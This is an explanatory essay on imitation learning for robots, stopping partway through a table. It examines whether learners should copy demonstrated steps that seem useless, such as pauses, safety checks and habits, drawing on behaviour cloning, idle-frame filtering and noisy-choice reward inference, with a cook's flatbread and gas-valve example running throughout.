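# When imitation learners should copy demonstrated steps that appear to do nothing

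## Demonstrated steps that appear to do nothing

Imitation learning methods train machines, mostly robots, from examples of someone doing a task. For instance, a person makes bread on camera or steers the robot's arms through the job, and an algorithm learns from the recording, so nobody has to write out the movements. But people seldom do a task in the fewest possible steps. They check things, tidy up, repeat themselves, and do things whose purpose a stranger could not guess. A robot that learns from them can copy such a step or leave it out, and either choice is sometimes wrong.

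Suppose a kitchen robot learns from a video of a cook making flatbread for her family. She wipes her hands on a cloth, mixes flour and water, and kneads the dough. She taps the rolling pin twice on the counter. She covers the dough and leaves it for half an hour, then pinches off a piece and stretches it slowly in front of the camera. She rolls the dough out and cooks it over a gas flame. Afterwards she turns off the burner, closes the valve on the gas cylinder, and bends down to sniff for gas. When everyone has sat down, she says grace and they eat. In the video, only the mixing, kneading, rolling and cooking visibly affect the bread. Which of the other steps should the robot repeat?

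Companies now buy recordings of this sort in bulk. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reported that people across India earn money by filming themselves doing domestic jobs. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, described a start-up that has gig workers make first-person videos and whose customers include three frontier AI labs. Household robots are also arriving. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) covered one that, according to its maker, can chop vegetables and fold towels.

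Such videos record what the person saw and what their hands did. *HumanCOIN* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves open why an action happened when and how it did. To address this, its 12,500 hours of first-person recordings include estimates of where the wearer was looking, forearm muscle signals for a fifth of the hours, and brain recordings for 500 hours. All of these signals slightly precede the movement, so they might show that the cook was about to reach for the valve. They would not show whether she closes it because her mother always did or because of a leak last winter, and the paper does not claim that they establish intent.

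### Why a step can look useless

A step seems useless when the observer cannot see it affect the result. This depends as much on what the observer can see as on the step itself, and it has at least seven possible explanations.

- The step may be a mistake or a habit. The double tap of the rolling pin does nothing, and the cook might be surprised to hear that she does it. People also reach for the wrong jar and put it back. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field, warn that imperfect demonstrators put errors into the data and that the learner may then reproduce them.

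- Its effect may come later, or somewhere the camera cannot reach. While the dough rests, the flour takes up water and the gluten relaxes, so the dough rolls out without springing back. For half an hour the video shows a cloth over a bowl. Had the cook handled raw chicken beforehand, washing her hands would have mattered to someone's stomach a day later, and the bread would have looked the same. Anthropologists' standard example is the long preparation of cassava, a root that can poison people who eat it badly processed.

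- It may matter only when something has gone wrong. Sniffing for gas changes nothing on an evening without a leak. Suppose the cylinder leaks one evening in a thousand: a collection of 500 evenings then has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no leak at all, and in that collection the check is a pure waste of time. Some robotics research does treat information-gathering as a part of the skill. *BEAC* (2025) deals with robots that must push objects they cannot see, where the demonstrator has to explore before acting. Its method trains one policy for switching between exploring and acting, and another for the task actions themselves; the tests included the removal of a buried rock.

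- It may back up another step. The burner knob stops the gas, and so does the cylinder valve. With the knob off, closing the valve makes no difference; with the valve closed, neither does the knob. A learner that tries out omissions one at a time will find that it can drop either, and may go on to drop both.

- Other people may care about it. If the family expects grace before a meal, a dinner without it has gone wrong, whatever the state of the bread. The same goes for keeping a separate knife for a vegetarian guest, who could not taste the difference and would still mind.

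- The cook may value it for itself. Perhaps she says grace when she eats alone. Perhaps she owns a mixer and kneads by hand because she likes kneading. With steps like these it is unclear that a robot could do them on her behalf at all: a machine reciting grace to an empty kitchen has reproduced the sound and possibly nothing else.

- It may be there to teach. The cook stretches the dough at the camera so that whoever is watching can see how elastic it should be. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, note that a teacher can add intent to a demonstration through the choice of examples and the way of presenting them, for instance by narrating. The stretch carries information about when to start rolling. A robot that repeats it every evening has missed the point, and so has one that deletes it before training.

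One step can have several of these reasons behind it. The cook may wipe her hands out of habit, to get a better grip on the bowl, because her mother-in-law is watching, or because the video is meant for beginners, and the footage would look the same whatever the reason.

*‘Over-imitation’*, by the psychologists Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines overimitation as copying actions that the observer can perceive to be unnecessary for the goal. In the founding experiment, this meant copying pointless actions on a transparent puzzle box. When the box was opaque, copying everything was a reasonable way to deal with a hidden mechanism, and Hoehl and colleagues class it as learning how the object works. The rolling-pin tap is like the transparent box, at least for anyone who knows about dough, while resting the dough is more like the opaque one. A robot that understands little about kitchens is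 in the opaque-box situation for nearly every step, so results about children who can see that a step is useless do not directly apply to it.

### What the main methods take in and give out

A demonstration is a recording of someone carrying out a task, as a sequence of situations and actions. An imitation learner uses a set of demonstrations to produce a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. However, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain that some datasets contain only the sequence of situations, so the learner has to work out which actions would have produced it. For example, an ordinary video of a cook contains no motor commands for a robot arm.

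Behaviour cloning uses recorded pairs of situation and action to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action in each situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), presents it as a standard prediction problem. The engineer chooses a form for the policy π, such as a neural network, and a measure of the gap between the action π(*x*) it predicts in situation *x* and the expert's recorded action *u*. The engineer then adjusts the policy to make that gap as small as possible across the dataset. The calculation does not include the purpose of an action, so in the plain version an error in predicting the tap of the rolling pin counts as much as an equal error in predicting the turn of the burner knob.

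Reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, uses demonstrations to infer a reward function, which assigns a score *R*(*x*, *u*) to each action in each situation. The function is chosen so that the demonstrated behaviour scores as good or the best available. A further computation finds a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe direct copying as learning "how" an expert solves a task, and reward inference as learning "why" the expert behaves that way. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Behaviour cloning might learn to turn right at a particular junction, which is no help at a junction the expert never visited. Reward inference might learn that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which applies anywhere.

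Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One possible reward for the cook depends only on how good the bread is and how soon it is served, which makes the minute spent saying grace a mistake. Another gives grace a value of its own, so the minute is well spent. The demonstrations can fit both if the method allows for some human error, but a robot that maximised the first reward would skip grace and go straight from stove to table.

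Hoehl and colleagues use "emulation", a term from psychology, to mean achieving a demonstrator's result in one's own way, without deliberately copying the means. Hillier and colleagues use it to mean reproducing actions and outcomes without modelling the intent behind them. The two senses are nearly opposite on whether the learner copies actions, so the intended sense needs checking in each paper. A robot that emulated the cook in Hoehl's sense would aim for a stack of flatbread on the table. It would omit the sniff and the grace unless someone had included them in the description of the result.

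*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a demonstration current robots can carry over to a changed scene. In one example, a person steeps a tea bag on video. The robot may then find the same table, the same things rearranged, loose leaves instead of the bag, or only matcha powder, which it has to mix instead of steeping. Four models attempted real-world tasks of this kind after pretraining and fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task. On average, they succeeded about 40 per cent of the time when the objects were the same or their replacements worked the same way, and 29 per cent when a replacement had to be used differently.

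Zhou and colleagues see the central challenge as determining which aspects of the demonstrated behaviour the robot should preserve in the new scene. Their benchmark focuses on the visible goal. In simulation, the automatic success rate counts the attempts that end with all the goal conditions met, while human raters separately score how well an attempt imitates the video. A robot that skipped the sniff for gas would lose nothing on the automatic score unless a designer had listed the sniff as a goal. A high automatic score therefore shows almost nothing about how the robot treats steps that seem useless.

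### False pruning and false copying

Pruning means removing a step, either from the demonstrations before training or from the learned behaviour afterwards. False pruning is leaving out a step that mattered, and false copying is keeping one that did not.

In the cook's kitchen, the two errors harm different people. If the robot wrongly drops the gas check, the victim is whoever is in the house when the gas leaks, perhaps a year later. That could be a neighbour who never saw the demonstration and had no say in the robot's use. Until then, the robot looks slightly more efficient than the cook. Other cases of false pruning are noticed sooner. If the robot doesn't let the dough rest, the family finds the bread tough that evening, and if it leaves out grace, they notice before they start eating.

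Copying an unnecessary step mostly wastes the owner's time, in small amounts that begin on the first day. The rolling-pin tap takes a second or two per meal. Resting the batter wastes half an hour if the owner has switched to one that needs no rest. The owner can at least see these delays and complain about them, whereas nobody can complain about a leak that has not happened yet. Copied steps can also do harm. If the cook wipes her hands on the cloth that later dries the plates, a robot that copies her will spread whatever was on its grippers to the plates, and the harm will fall on the people who eat from them.

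A robot can also copy a step without achieving its purpose. It may bend down beside the stove exactly as the cook did to check for gas, but have no sensor that detects it. Even with a sensor, its training would not cover how to respond to a leak, because the air was clean on every recorded evening, so no demonstration shows the cook smelling gas, opening the window and getting everyone out. An observer comparing the robot with the video would still mark the step as copied.

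### The default and the evidence

Gammelli and colleagues list "What should we learn to imitate?" among the basic design questions of the field because demonstrations often contain much information irrelevant to the task. The question can be narrowed for seemingly useless steps. When demonstrations include a step that has no visible effect and that nobody has explained, should the learner by default keep the step, drop it, ask someone, or run an omission test, which means deliberately leaving the step out to see whether anything changes? And what evidence should move the learner away from that default?

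Every imitation method has a default for handling steps that appear to do nothing, whether or not its designer chose one. Behaviour cloning tends to keep any step it can predict, and emulation drops any step that isn't reflected in the result. With reward inference, whether a step is kept depends on which candidate rewards the designer included. If none of them can assign value to a prayer, adding more recordings of prayers won't change that.

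Possible evidence includes recordings of other cooks making the same bread, recordings of this cook when she is alone or in a hurry, her own explanation of each step, independent knowledge of gas and gluten, and the results of leaving a step out. None of these works for all seven reasons. If she skips the tap but still closes the valve on a rushed evening, that suggests she takes only the valve seriously, though she could be wrong about both. Her explanation helps with the grace but may be worthless for the resting if all she knows is that her mother did it. Skipping the resting step for one evening will show what it does for the dough, but skipping the gas check for one evening will almost certainly show nothing, whether or not the check is worth making.

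## How robots trained by direct copying handle pauses and idle motion

The simplest step with no visible effect is a pause. People recording demonstrations wait before they start, stop to line up a grasp, or hesitate because the controls are awkward. Sometimes they wait because the task requires it, as when dough has to rest. Behaviour cloning has trouble with all of these pauses and can produce a robot that stops altogether, so many training pipelines now include explicit rules for removing them.

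### What the training objective counts

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoMaGen*, which describes a system for generating robot demonstrations in simulation, give the behaviour-cloning objective in one line:

minimise over θ the average of −log π_θ(*a* | *s*), taken over all pairs (*s*, *a*) in the dataset

Here *s* is a recorded situation, *a* is the action the demonstrator took in it, θ is the policy's set of adjustable numbers, and π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The penalty −log π is 0 when this probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

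Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, derive this formula from a more natural aim, matching the policy π* of a teacher who makes no mistakes. They measure the mismatch between π* and π_θ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It equals a constant that training cannot change plus the average of −log π_θ(*a** | *s*), where *a** is the action the teacher meant to show. But the dataset contains the actions the teacher actually took. Ordinary behaviour cloning uses the recorded action *a* in place of *a**, so it also trains the robot to copy the teacher's habits and hesitations.

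The training formula doesn't account for a step's purpose, so a step's weight depends on how many frames it fills. At 30 frames per second, half an hour of resting dough fills 54,000 frames, and two seconds of closing the gas valve fill 60. Until the policy has learned to predict both, the resting step has 900 times as much influence on training as closing the valve.

Direct copying also teaches a robot the idle-looking steps that engineers add on purpose. In Li and colleagues' generated demonstrations, the robot tries to fold in its arms and torso after handling an object. Folding does nothing for the object it has just put down, but it makes the next drive across the room safer. A policy cloned from those recordings learns the folding the same way it would learn a demonstrator's nervous habit.

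### A pause with no way out

Suppose the cook rests her hands beside the board for a moment before she picks up the rolling pin. Each of ten recordings contains nine frames in which her hands stay still and one in which they start to move, and all hundred frames look alike. If *p* is the policy's probability of holding still, the total penalty is −90 log *p* − 10 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.9. At that value training has fully succeeded, because the policy matches the frequencies in the recordings.

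The robot's next move depends on how it chooses an action from those probabilities. If it always takes the most likely action, it holds still. Nothing in the scene changes, so the next image and the most likely action stay the same, and the robot remains there until somebody intervenes. If it draws an action at random according to the probabilities, it has a one in ten chance of moving at each step, so it leaves after ten steps on average, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. It has about a 4 per cent chance of still being there after 30 steps.

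Many policies output a speed or a position instead of choosing from a list of actions, and their best prediction depends on how error is measured. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the recorded actions. This average is a tenth of the cook's speed, so the robot creeps out of the pause. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which is zero when more than half the frames are still.

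Random drawing gets the robot moving again, but it's a poor way to reproduce a wait that matters. For the resting dough, the chance of moving on at each frame would be 1 in 54,000, which gives the right average wait of half an hour. But the robot would start rolling within the first five minutes about 15 per cent of the time, and would still be waiting after an hour about 14 per cent of the time. To time the rest, the policy needs something that changes during it, such as a clock, a memory of when the wait began, or a visible difference in the dough.

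Current policies usually predict a sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. This helps when the chunk is longer than the pause, because every chunk that starts during the pause then includes the moment the pause ends.

### Deleting idle frames

Developers usually handle pauses by cutting the still frames out of the recordings before training. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an early open vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its developers trained it on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Cowling (2026) reports in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* that the model froze during evaluation until the developers filtered near-zero actions out of the training data. Cowling also notes that openpi, the code released by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, filters idle transitions from DROID, a large public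 collection of robot demonstrations.

More recent pipelines give exact thresholds. *SCAP* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trains a real arm to put roofs on toy houses, and counts a transition between two frames as idle when every joint turns by less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper opening changes by less than 0.1 millimetres. At 30 frames per second, this means every joint must be turning more slowly than about 0.17 degrees per second, so the rule catches little except real stillness. But it applies throughout the recording, to waits of any length, and makes no exception for frames around the moments when the gripper opens or closes.

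After the cut, each remaining frame's target is the next remaining frame, so the policy learns to go straight from the position before the wait to the position after it. Lin and colleagues confirm that the number of gripper openings and closings has not changed and that the robot's position does not jump across a cut. They warn that these checks do not justify removing contact waits when a robot is deployed. This matters because removing a pure wait always passes the position check. If a person holds two parts together for a minute while glue sets, the hand is in the same place before and after.

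*Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) filters demonstrations that an AI coding agent produces by writing programs to correct a robot model's failures in simulation. A frame counts as active if the hand has moved more than 1 millimetre along any axis, if any component of its rotation exceeds 3 milliradians, or if a finger has moved more than 0.1 millimetres. The pipeline preserves gripper transitions. The limit of 1 millimetre per frame is much coarser than it sounds, because at 20 frames per second, a hand moving straight towards a glass at just under 2 centimetres per second would count as idle.

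Teng and colleagues then apply a second filter, which drops whole trajectories that the original model predicts unusually poorly. This could remove a demonstration just because it includes an unfamiliar safety check. Their complete pipeline raised average success on one set of ten simulated tasks from 79.4 to 87.8 per cent, but that gain includes the effect of adding the corrective demonstrations, so it is weak evidence for the value of cutting idle frames. Developers who train language-model agents on recorded work face similar choices about which steps to cut.

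In the flatbread video, the cook checks for gas by bending down, staying still for a second or two while she breathes in, and straightening up. An idle-frame filter would keep the bending and straightening but remove the sniff. A robot with a gas sensor might need that pause to take a reading.

### An experiment on a low-cost arm

Cowling's study compares the same demonstrations with and without an idle stretch. One operator steered a small robot arm, which costs a few hundred dollars in parts, to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of these demonstrations and tested them on the real arm, allowing 30 seconds per attempt.

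Each recording began with a lead-in before the operator moved. The median lead-in lasted 2.8 seconds, and lead-ins made up 17.4 per cent of all frames. Diffusion Policy, one of the four policies, produces a sequence of actions by refining random noise in stages. When trained on the original recordings, it failed to start in 106 of 110 episodes. Cowling then cut the lead-in from every demonstration and retrained it the same way. It failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes, nine of them with models trained on only 12 demonstrations. Successful deliveries rose from 3 of 110 to 49 of 150.

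In the frozen episodes, the policy's commands stayed close to the starting position, so the arm was doing what the policy had learned and was not jammed. Cowling's simplest explanation is that the opening frames taught the policy to stay still when the arm is in the starting position.

There are some reasons for caution. Cowling tested the trimmed and untrimmed models on different days, and not always with the same random seeds. A newly trained untrimmed model, run alongside the trimmed ones as a control, failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes, so a change in the equipment is unlikely to explain the difference. But two other untrimmed models, which had originally failed to start in 27 of 30 episodes, failed in only 8 of 20 after being retrained with a setting that averages the network's weights over the course of training. Cowling does not interpret this result. Lighting also mattered, with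 five untrimmed models starting in 16 of 50 episodes in bright light, close to the conditions of the recordings, and in 2 of 50 in dim light.

The other three policies trained on the untrimmed recordings, with very different results. SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model, failed to start in 94 of 200 episodes. At 200 demonstrations, four versions that differed only in the randomness of training failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their ten episodes. In the episodes that did start, SmolVLA's success rate improved or held steady as demonstrations were added, from 11 per cent with 12 demonstrations to 71 per cent with 200.

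ACT, which learns from scratch, and π0.5, a large pretrained model, started moving in all 610 of their episodes. But ACT's median starting time rose from 0.6 seconds with 12 demonstrations to 1.3 seconds with 200, which would fit a policy that reproduces more of the lead-in when it is trained on more examples of it.

Cowling suggests that action chunk length explains part of the pattern. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predicted about 1.6 seconds ahead, less than the typical lead-in, so for the first frames of most demonstrations the whole target was to stay still. ACT predicted 3.3 seconds ahead, and most of its targets from the starting position included the departure. However, π0.5 also predicted only about 1.6 seconds ahead and never froze, so chunk length cannot be the full explanation.

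The bread example does not fully account for the result either. Diffusion Policy draws its actions at random, and it carried them out in chunks of 24, or 0.8 seconds, before predicting again. If every frame of a 2.8-second lead-in looked the same, a policy that reproduced the recorded frequencies would begin to move in more than a quarter of its chunks, and it would almost certainly have started within 30 seconds. One possible explanation is that small differences in the arm's position or the image distinguish the beginning of the lead-in from its end. A robot that holds still at the beginning would then never reach the situation in which the operator moved.

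Trimming the initial pause carried almost no risk in this task, because the operator was not waiting for anything and the delay did not affect the ball on the table. In a kitchen recording, the first three seconds might show the cook checking for a toddler before lighting the stove, and trimming them would remove that check from the demonstration.

### Pauses that mark a difficult moment

Pauses in the middle of a task are harder to dismiss. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) trained policies on nine simulated two-armed tasks, such as putting a glass on a rack, using 214 to 616 human demonstrations per task. They found that the demonstrators often paused or made very small movements just before a delicate manoeuvre, and that the policies got stuck in the same places. Their main policy idled in 84.9 per cent of its failed attempts.

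When the policy was stuck, its predicted actions varied only about a sixth as much as they did elsewhere. It was repeating one ineffective action rather than switching between alternatives. This is roughly what one would expect from the median calculation above, since Chen and colleagues trained the policy with a form of absolute error.

Chen and colleagues also tried the standard remedy. They removed small actions from the training data, meaning those that differed from the previous action by less than 0.0015, and had the robot carry out 40 steps between observations instead of 20. The share of failures that involved idling fell to 3.5 per cent, but overall success often fell too, even after extensive tuning. They think this is because small actions tend to occur where the task needs precision, so deleting them removes examples of careful work.

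That explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed two things at once and does not separate their effects. A robot that acts for 40 steps without a fresh observation is likely to be less precise, whatever its training data looked like. The experiment does show that getting rid of freezing does not necessarily make a robot better at the task.

One method leaves the pauses in the data. It detects idling while the robot is running and moves the arm part of the way back towards its starting position, and the policy then tries again. This raised the success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points in simulated tasks, and by 15 to 35 points when a real three-fingered hand had to fit a connector into a socket. Robots can idle even when the demonstrations contain no pauses. In the connector task, the demonstrations came from a policy trained in simulation and had no pauses for a filter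 to remove, yet 90 per cent of the base policy's failures involved idling.

People may also pause before a grasp because it is difficult with a particular set of controls, rather than because the grasp needs a pause. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared remote-controlled robot demonstrations with ones in which people moved a gripper by hand. They trained a model to predict how fast people move along each part of a path, and used it to give the slow remote-controlled recordings the pace of the handheld ones. The arm sped up by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases, but only 1.28 while travelling between them, because people slow down less near grasps and releases when they use a handheld gripper, so at least some of the hesitation came from the remote controls.

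Retiming keeps the path of a demonstration but changes its timing. Moon and colleagues base the new timing on the distance the hand and gripper have moved. A pause adds no distance, so all its frames get the same new timestamp. In a test with a real arm stacking three cups, a policy trained on the retimed demonstrations took 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 for one trained on the recorded timing. Each succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. A policy trained on just the fastest quarter of the recordings succeeded in only 9 of 30, though it also had far fewer examples to learn from.

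Retiming is less drastic than deletion, because the speed model learns from the time people took over each 2 centimetres of path, including any stops. The retimed motion therefore slows down where fast demonstrators linger. But the slowest speed the model can represent is 1 millimetre per second, so a 2-centimetre stretch can last about 20 seconds at most, which is too short for dough that needs to rest for half an hour. Some of the other methods that Moon and colleagues review speed up only the parts that need little precision. DemoSpeedup, for example, identifies these parts from the spread of a trained policy's predictions. This protects a careful grasp but not a rest during which nobody touches the dough, because the rest needs no precision.

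### Waiting that the task needs

*CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) uses a filter designed to keep deliberate waits. Its demonstrations come from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and avoids monsters. They were recorded from AI players trained by trial and error, and about half of the actions were "no operation". Some of these pauses were useful, because the players were sheltering from monsters or standing beside a stone that blocked a skeleton's arrows.

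The filter removes runs of inaction shorter than 20 steps and all inaction during sleep, but keeps the longer waits. This cut the share of inactive steps from about 50 per cent to 3 per cent. A policy trained on the filtered data scored 97.68 on the game's 22 achievements, compared with 95.48 for one trained on all the data. Park and colleagues write that complete filtering hinders strategic waiting, but they compared only these two versions, so the results don't show what removing every wait would have done. The difference between the two scores is also fairly small for 100 test games per version.

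Treating long pauses as deliberate is a sensible guess in a game where the useful pauses are long. In a kitchen, the same rule would keep the wait while dough rests but wrongly remove a short pause to sniff for gas.

The robot experiments used tasks that do not require waiting: picking up a ball, stacking cups and racking a glass. Crafter comes closer to a direct test of removing idle frames from work that requires waiting, because one of its achievements is eating a plant, which has to ripen first. A direct test could use the task of holding a cup under a slow dispenser until it is full. It would train one policy on each of three versions of the same recordings: one unchanged, one with every idle frame removed, and one with only short pauses removed. A robot trained without any idle frames might well put the cup in place and immediately take it out again, a failure that a ball-and-basket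 task cannot reveal.

A robot should also do nothing when nobody has asked it to act. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six trained vision-language-action models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. Each model ran 200 episodes, and the arm moved in every one. Five of the six completed some task in the scene, unasked, in between 30.5 and 94 per cent of episodes. Two of the models also received impossible requests, such as to eat the cream cheese, and started moving every time. Jang and colleagues then began every instruction with an order to stay put unless there was a task, but this stopped none of the six.

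Jang and colleagues point to the training data. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some pipelines also delete the stationary steps, so the data has no example of a robot being asked to hold still. They did not test whether the deletion contributes, and pairing every instruction with movement might be enough to cause the problem. If the deletion does contribute, then cutting idle frames, which got Cowling's arm moving, also makes it harder for a robot to hold still when asked.

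Adding examples of stillness helped only in part. Jang and colleagues retrained one model after replacing 15 per cent of the instructions with blanks, vague remarks or random letters and making holding still the correct response to them. The retrained versions no longer completed tasks when given such instructions, but they did not all stay in place reliably. Across these inputs, one version kept the arm within 5 centimetres of its starting point in at least 87.5 per cent of episodes, while another did so in between 1 and 57 per cent, although the two differed only in the randomness of training. The arms drifted because tiny predicted movements added up over 300 steps. When the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, all the retrained versions still started moving, as before.

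### Rewriting what the teacher showed

A method can also keep every frame but treat the recorded actions as approximate. Sagheb and Losey assume that each demonstrated action is an intended action plus an error, *a* = *a** + ε, and that all the demonstrations are meant to convey one consistent policy. Their method, Counter-BC, treats every action within a chosen distance Δ of the recorded one as something the teacher might have meant. During training, it can use any of these actions as the target, and it favours a policy that is confident about which action to take in each situation.

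Sagheb and Losey give the example of air hockey, where a person steering a robot arm sometimes narrowly misses the puck. Ordinary behaviour cloning learns to miss occasionally, whereas Counter-BC can treat the misses as poorly aimed hits. They tested Counter-BC with artificial noise and with demonstrations from 20 people, and report that it learned more effective policies than methods that copy the recorded actions or ignore some of them.

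The assumption suits a shaky hand on a joystick, but it fails when the demonstrator intended a small departure. Suppose nine recordings show a cook's hand moving steadily at 3 centimetres per second past a pan, and in the tenth she stops above it because she feels that it is too hot. The camera does not record heat, so the ten situations look the same. If Δ is 3 centimetres per second or more, the method can treat the stop as a clumsy attempt to keep moving. It can then explain all ten recordings with a single action, so the robot does not learn to stop.

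Counter-BC is therefore most likely to erase a deliberate step when the step differs from the usual action by less than Δ, most demonstrations lack it, and the recorded situation does not include the reason for it. A rare check can easily meet all three conditions. The double tap of the rolling pin does not, because the cook does it every time, so the method would treat it as part of the policy she meant to convey. Models of noisy demonstrators in reward inference must also separate error from intention.

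The designer sets Δ, and Sagheb and Losey recommend a small value for expert teachers and a larger one for inexperienced ones. That advice is hard to follow when the teacher is an expert at the task but new to the robot, such as someone who has made flatbread for thirty years but is using a robot controller for the first time.

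## How reward and preference inference explains an extra step

Reward inference assumes that people mostly do what serves their goals but sometimes make mistakes. If a cook closes the valve on the gas cylinder every evening, either she makes the same mistake every evening or closing it serves one of her goals. Which explanation comes out as more likely depends partly on numbers that the designer chooses in advance.

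### The noisy-choice model

Most methods of reward inference share one formula for human behaviour, known as the noisy-choice or Boltzmann-rational model. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use it for people who guide a robot arm by hand. If *R*(*x*) is the reward of a behaviour *x*, then

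P(*x*) = exp(β*R*(*x*)) / Σ exp(β*R*(*x′*))

where the sum runs over every behaviour *x′* that the person could have chosen. Better behaviours are more likely, and cheap mistakes are more common than expensive ones. The number β (beta) is the assumed reliability of the demonstrator. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity she always picks the best option.

A short route through the flatbread task has a reward of 7. Adding one extra step, closing the valve, lowers the reward to 6 because the step takes time and does nothing for the bread. With β at 1 and only these two options, the cook includes the extra step with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁷), or 0.27. Ten demonstrations that all include the step then have a likelihood of about 2 in a million.

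If closing the valve is itself worth 3 to her, the longer route earns 9 against 7 for the shorter one. The probability that she takes the longer route rises to 0.88, and the likelihood of her taking it ten times out of ten is about 0.28. Even a learner that gives the hypothesis that she values closing the valve a prior of only 1 in 1,000 will come to favor it after enough such evenings.

| Demonstrations, all with the step | Likelihood if the step is worth nothing | Likelihood if it is worth 3 | Probability that it is worth 3 |
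|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.68 | 3.4% |
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.47 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.000002 | 0.28 | 99.3% |

Each demonstration multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so the balance tips at the sixth. Psychologists have modelled children's copying with similar arithmetic.

The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on β. At β = 5, two are enough to overturn the same prior, because a reliable cook would hardly ever waste a step. At β = 0.1, it takes 48. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current methods that keep a probability for each candidate reward still need the designer to set β by hand. A wrong β does less damage when the learner can scale the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that β and the reward only appear multiplied together, so a cook with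 twice the assumed β looks just like one with the assumed β who cares twice as much about everything. In the example, the rewards are fixed at 7, 6 and 3, so β has to be about right.

Seeing her perform the step on all ten evenings also reveals little about how much she values it. A value of 300 fits the recordings slightly better than a value of 3, since it makes the step practically certain. Evenings when she skips the step are more informative. If she closes the valve on eight evenings out of ten, the best-fitting value is about 2.4. A robot that has only ever seen a step performed could give tapping a rolling pin the same priority as a step that protects someone's life.

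### When the right explanation is missing

Suppose the designer's candidate rewards cover only the quality of the bread and the time it takes. The valve step then lowers the reward by 1 under every candidate, so the learner can improve the fit only by changing β. The probability of the extra step is 1/(1 + e^β), which is highest, at one half, when β is zero. The learner therefore fits the demonstrations best by treating the cook's choices as random. The likelihood of seeing the step ten times out of ten is then 1 in 1,024, about 500 times higher than at β = 1.

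That conclusion also affects what the learner can infer from everything else she does. Suppose that in the same ten recordings she always carries the hot pan round the far side of the table, away from her child's chair, although the near side is just as quick. With β at 1, these recordings favour the hypothesis that the detour is worth 2 to her over the hypothesis that she doesn't care, by 288 to 1. With β at zero they favour neither, because a random person's choices reveal nothing about her preferences. If the learner fits a single β to both the detour and the unexplained valve step, β comes out at about 0.42 for a cook who values the detour. The ratio then falls to 2.8 to 1, so including the valve step removes nearly all the evidence that she cares about keeping the hot pan away from her child.

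Bobu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a cup-moving robot that could consider three concerns: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. They gave it a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, which was not one of the three. The robot then assigned almost equal probability to all its hypotheses about the three concerns, and favored the lowest values of β.

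Bobu and colleagues use this as a warning signal. If β is low under every hypothesis, the robot probably lacks the concept it needs, and it can stop and ask. They also suggest that in some settings it could disregard the input and carry on. For a seemingly useless step, that would mean pruning exactly those steps whose purpose the designer failed to anticipate. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal can also fail, because a learner with many hypotheses may find one that fits the odd behaviour fairly well and mistake a missing concept for a little noise.

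### Copied steps and repeated evidence

The table multiplies together one likelihood for each demonstration, as Bobu and colleagues' algorithm does. This is correct only if the demonstrations are independent of one another, given the person's reward and β.

Suppose instead that the ten recordings come from ten cooks, and nine of them learned the recipe by copying the tenth exactly. Those nine would have included the step whether or not it was worth anything, so their recordings are equally likely under both hypotheses. Only the tenth cook's recording changes the odds, by a factor of 3.3 instead of 142,000, and the probability that the step is worth 3 stays at 0.3 per cent.

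Partial copying weakens the evidence nearly as much as full copying. If each later cook copies with probability 0.9 and otherwise decides for herself, all ten recordings together shift the odds by a factor of about 5.8, as much as one and a half independent cooks would. A learner without information about who taught whom will be far too confident, and more videos from the same village will increase its overconfidence.

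One person's repeated demonstrations may also reflect a single choice. If the cook closed the valve on her first evening for no reason and has done it automatically ever since, her ten recordings are evidence of only one decision. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that repeated suboptimal actions of this kind cause errors in inference based on noisy choice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites earlier theoretical work showing that, even with unlimited data, the noisy-choice model leads to the right policy only if people take the best action more often than any other. This condition allows for occasional slips but not for a bad habit that never lapses.

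### Preference, belief, constraint or habit

The valve has at least four explanations that fit the recordings about equally well.

| Why she closes the valve | Likelihood of ten out of ten | What a robot should do |
|---|---|---|
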